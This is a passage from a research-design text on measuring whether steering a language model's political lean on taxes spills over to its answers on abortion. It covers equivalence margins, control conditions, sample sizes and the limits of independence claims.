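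Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to use two one-sided tests to show that a shift is negligible. The researcher first sets a margin, say 0.10 on a scale where −1 is fully left and +1 is fully right, then tests whether the data rule out a shift of −0.10 or lower and whether they rule out a shift of +0.10 or higher. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the shift is negligible by that standard. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10.

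Suppose an intervention moves tax answers by 1.0 and abortion answers by 0.03. The conclusion depends on the interval around the 0.03. The last row shows a larger estimate for comparison.

| Shift in abortion | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | The data support negligible spillover |
| 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.18 | Inconclusive |
| 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Spillover exists but is negligible |
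| 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.24 | Spillover is larger than the margin |

The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because choosing a margin of 0.20 afterward would turn the inconclusive result into a success. The margin should reflect the smallest effect that matters. In studies of back pain, researchers have used 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. On the political scale, 0.10 equals one answer in 20 switching from left to right. If an earlier study claimed to find spillover, the researcher can instead use the "small telescopes" rule described in *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which sets the margin at the effect that the earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting.

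The margin also has to fit the strength of the intervention. If a weak tax vector moved tax answers by only 0.2, a margin of 0.10 would allow abortion answers to shift half as much. The researcher should therefore require a minimum shift in tax answers.

Correlations between personas' leans need a margin as well. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* used ±0.15, registered in advance. With that margin, about 380 personas would give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if the true correlation were zero. Much smaller samples are risky, because *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that the usual test does not keep to its stated error rate when the sample and the margin are both small.

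### A full design for taxes and abortion

A convincing study could test the base and assistant versions of two models from different families, intervening at an early, a middle and a late layer. It could use four types of prompts: statements worded for and against each policy, multiple-choice questions with shuffled options, open questions scored for the position taken, and questions answered by personas without political labels. Testing both from taxes to abortion and from abortion to taxes would give 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations.

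Before the main experiment, the researchers would register the prompts, scoring, doses and margins. They could develop their vectors on a fifth of the questions and leave the rest untouched until the end, much as He and colleagues did with photographs of faces. For each vector, they would take half the difference between the effects of steering left and steering right, which cancels any effect that is the same in both directions. Each combination would include the following conditions, shown for interventions on taxes.

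| Condition | Intervention and measurement | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | Tax vector, measured on tax questions | A shift of at least 0.8 |
| Positive control | Vector from income tax questions, measured on wealth tax questions | A shift clearly above 0.10 |
| Planted link | Tax vector, in a copy with a link built in, measured on abortion | The test reports spillover |
| Generic disruption | Vector of equal length for tea against coffee, measured on abortion | A baseline for the main test |
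| Main test | Tax vector, measured on abortion | A 90% interval within ±0.10 |

To build the planted link, the researchers would add k(t · h)a to the activations at a later layer, which copies part of the tax lean onto the abortion direction. They would choose k so that the tax vector moves abortion answers by 0.15. If they then measure negligible spillover in the altered copy, their method can't detect a link of that size, and negligible spillover in the original model is not evidence that the opinions are independent. The vector for tea against coffee shows how much abortion answers move when the researchers push the model in an unrelated direction.

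Researchers would test the same models with erasure on balanced texts and with crossed fine-tuning, using at least five random orders of the fine-tuning data. They would measure the correlation between opinions on the two topics across about 400 personas. They would also report the angle between the topic directions, corrected for noise, to describe the model's geometry.

The number of prompts needed depends on how much the effect varies between prompts. If its standard deviation is 0.6 and there is no spillover, a single combination needs about 310 independent prompts for an 80% chance of passing. A claim about all 96 combinations requires all of them to pass. Even if each had a 95% chance, they would all pass less than 1% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. About 880 prompts per combination would raise the chance that all of them pass to roughly 90%. The prompts need to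 ask different questions, because twenty paraphrases of one question do not count as twenty independent prompts. A smaller study could make its main claim about the average across combinations and report the worst one separately.

The next table gives the strongest conclusion that each outcome supports.

| Outcome | Strongest justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The tax vector does not move tax answers | "The intervention failed, so the link remains untested." |
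| The positive control or planted link fails | "This study could not have detected spillover reliably." |
| The main interval extends beyond the margin on either side and includes 0 | "The result is inconclusive." |
| Abortion moves, but the tea and coffee vector moves it just as much | "We found disruption, and no evidence of a political link." |
| The abortion vector moves taxes, but not the reverse | "The abortion lean influences tax answers in these models." |
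| All steering results lie within the margin, but fine-tuning spills over | "Steering one lean at these layers leaves the other within 0.10, but training on one topic changes both." |
| All steering results lie within the margin, but leans correlate across personas | "The leans vary together, and the cause lies outside the interventions we tested." |
| Steering, erasure, fine-tuning and correlation results all lie within their margins | "In these models, and for these prompts and interventions, the opinions are independent within the stated margins." |

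### Why no experiment can support an unlimited claim

The last conclusion in the table is strong, but it covers only what the researchers tested. A model might connect taxes and abortion only in prompts that mention a particular politician. If 3,000 prompts chosen at random from one kind show no link, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind would show one, but they learn nothing about other kinds.

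Interventions can't prove independence either. *LEACE* notes that a network could in principle encode a concept cryptographically, so that no practical method could find it or erase it. There is no evidence that models encode political opinions this way, but because they could, a link between two topics might exist even if every known method failed to find it. Reading the weights directly would not settle the question. All the layers share one residual stream, so there is always some path by which one topic could affect the other, and only measurement can show how large the effect is.

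A limited claim is enough for most purposes. Before fine-tuning a model on tax policy, a developer can use crossed fine-tuning with the same method to establish that the model's answers about abortion will not change by more than a tolerable amount. This works even if the two opinions share a direction that the training does not change.
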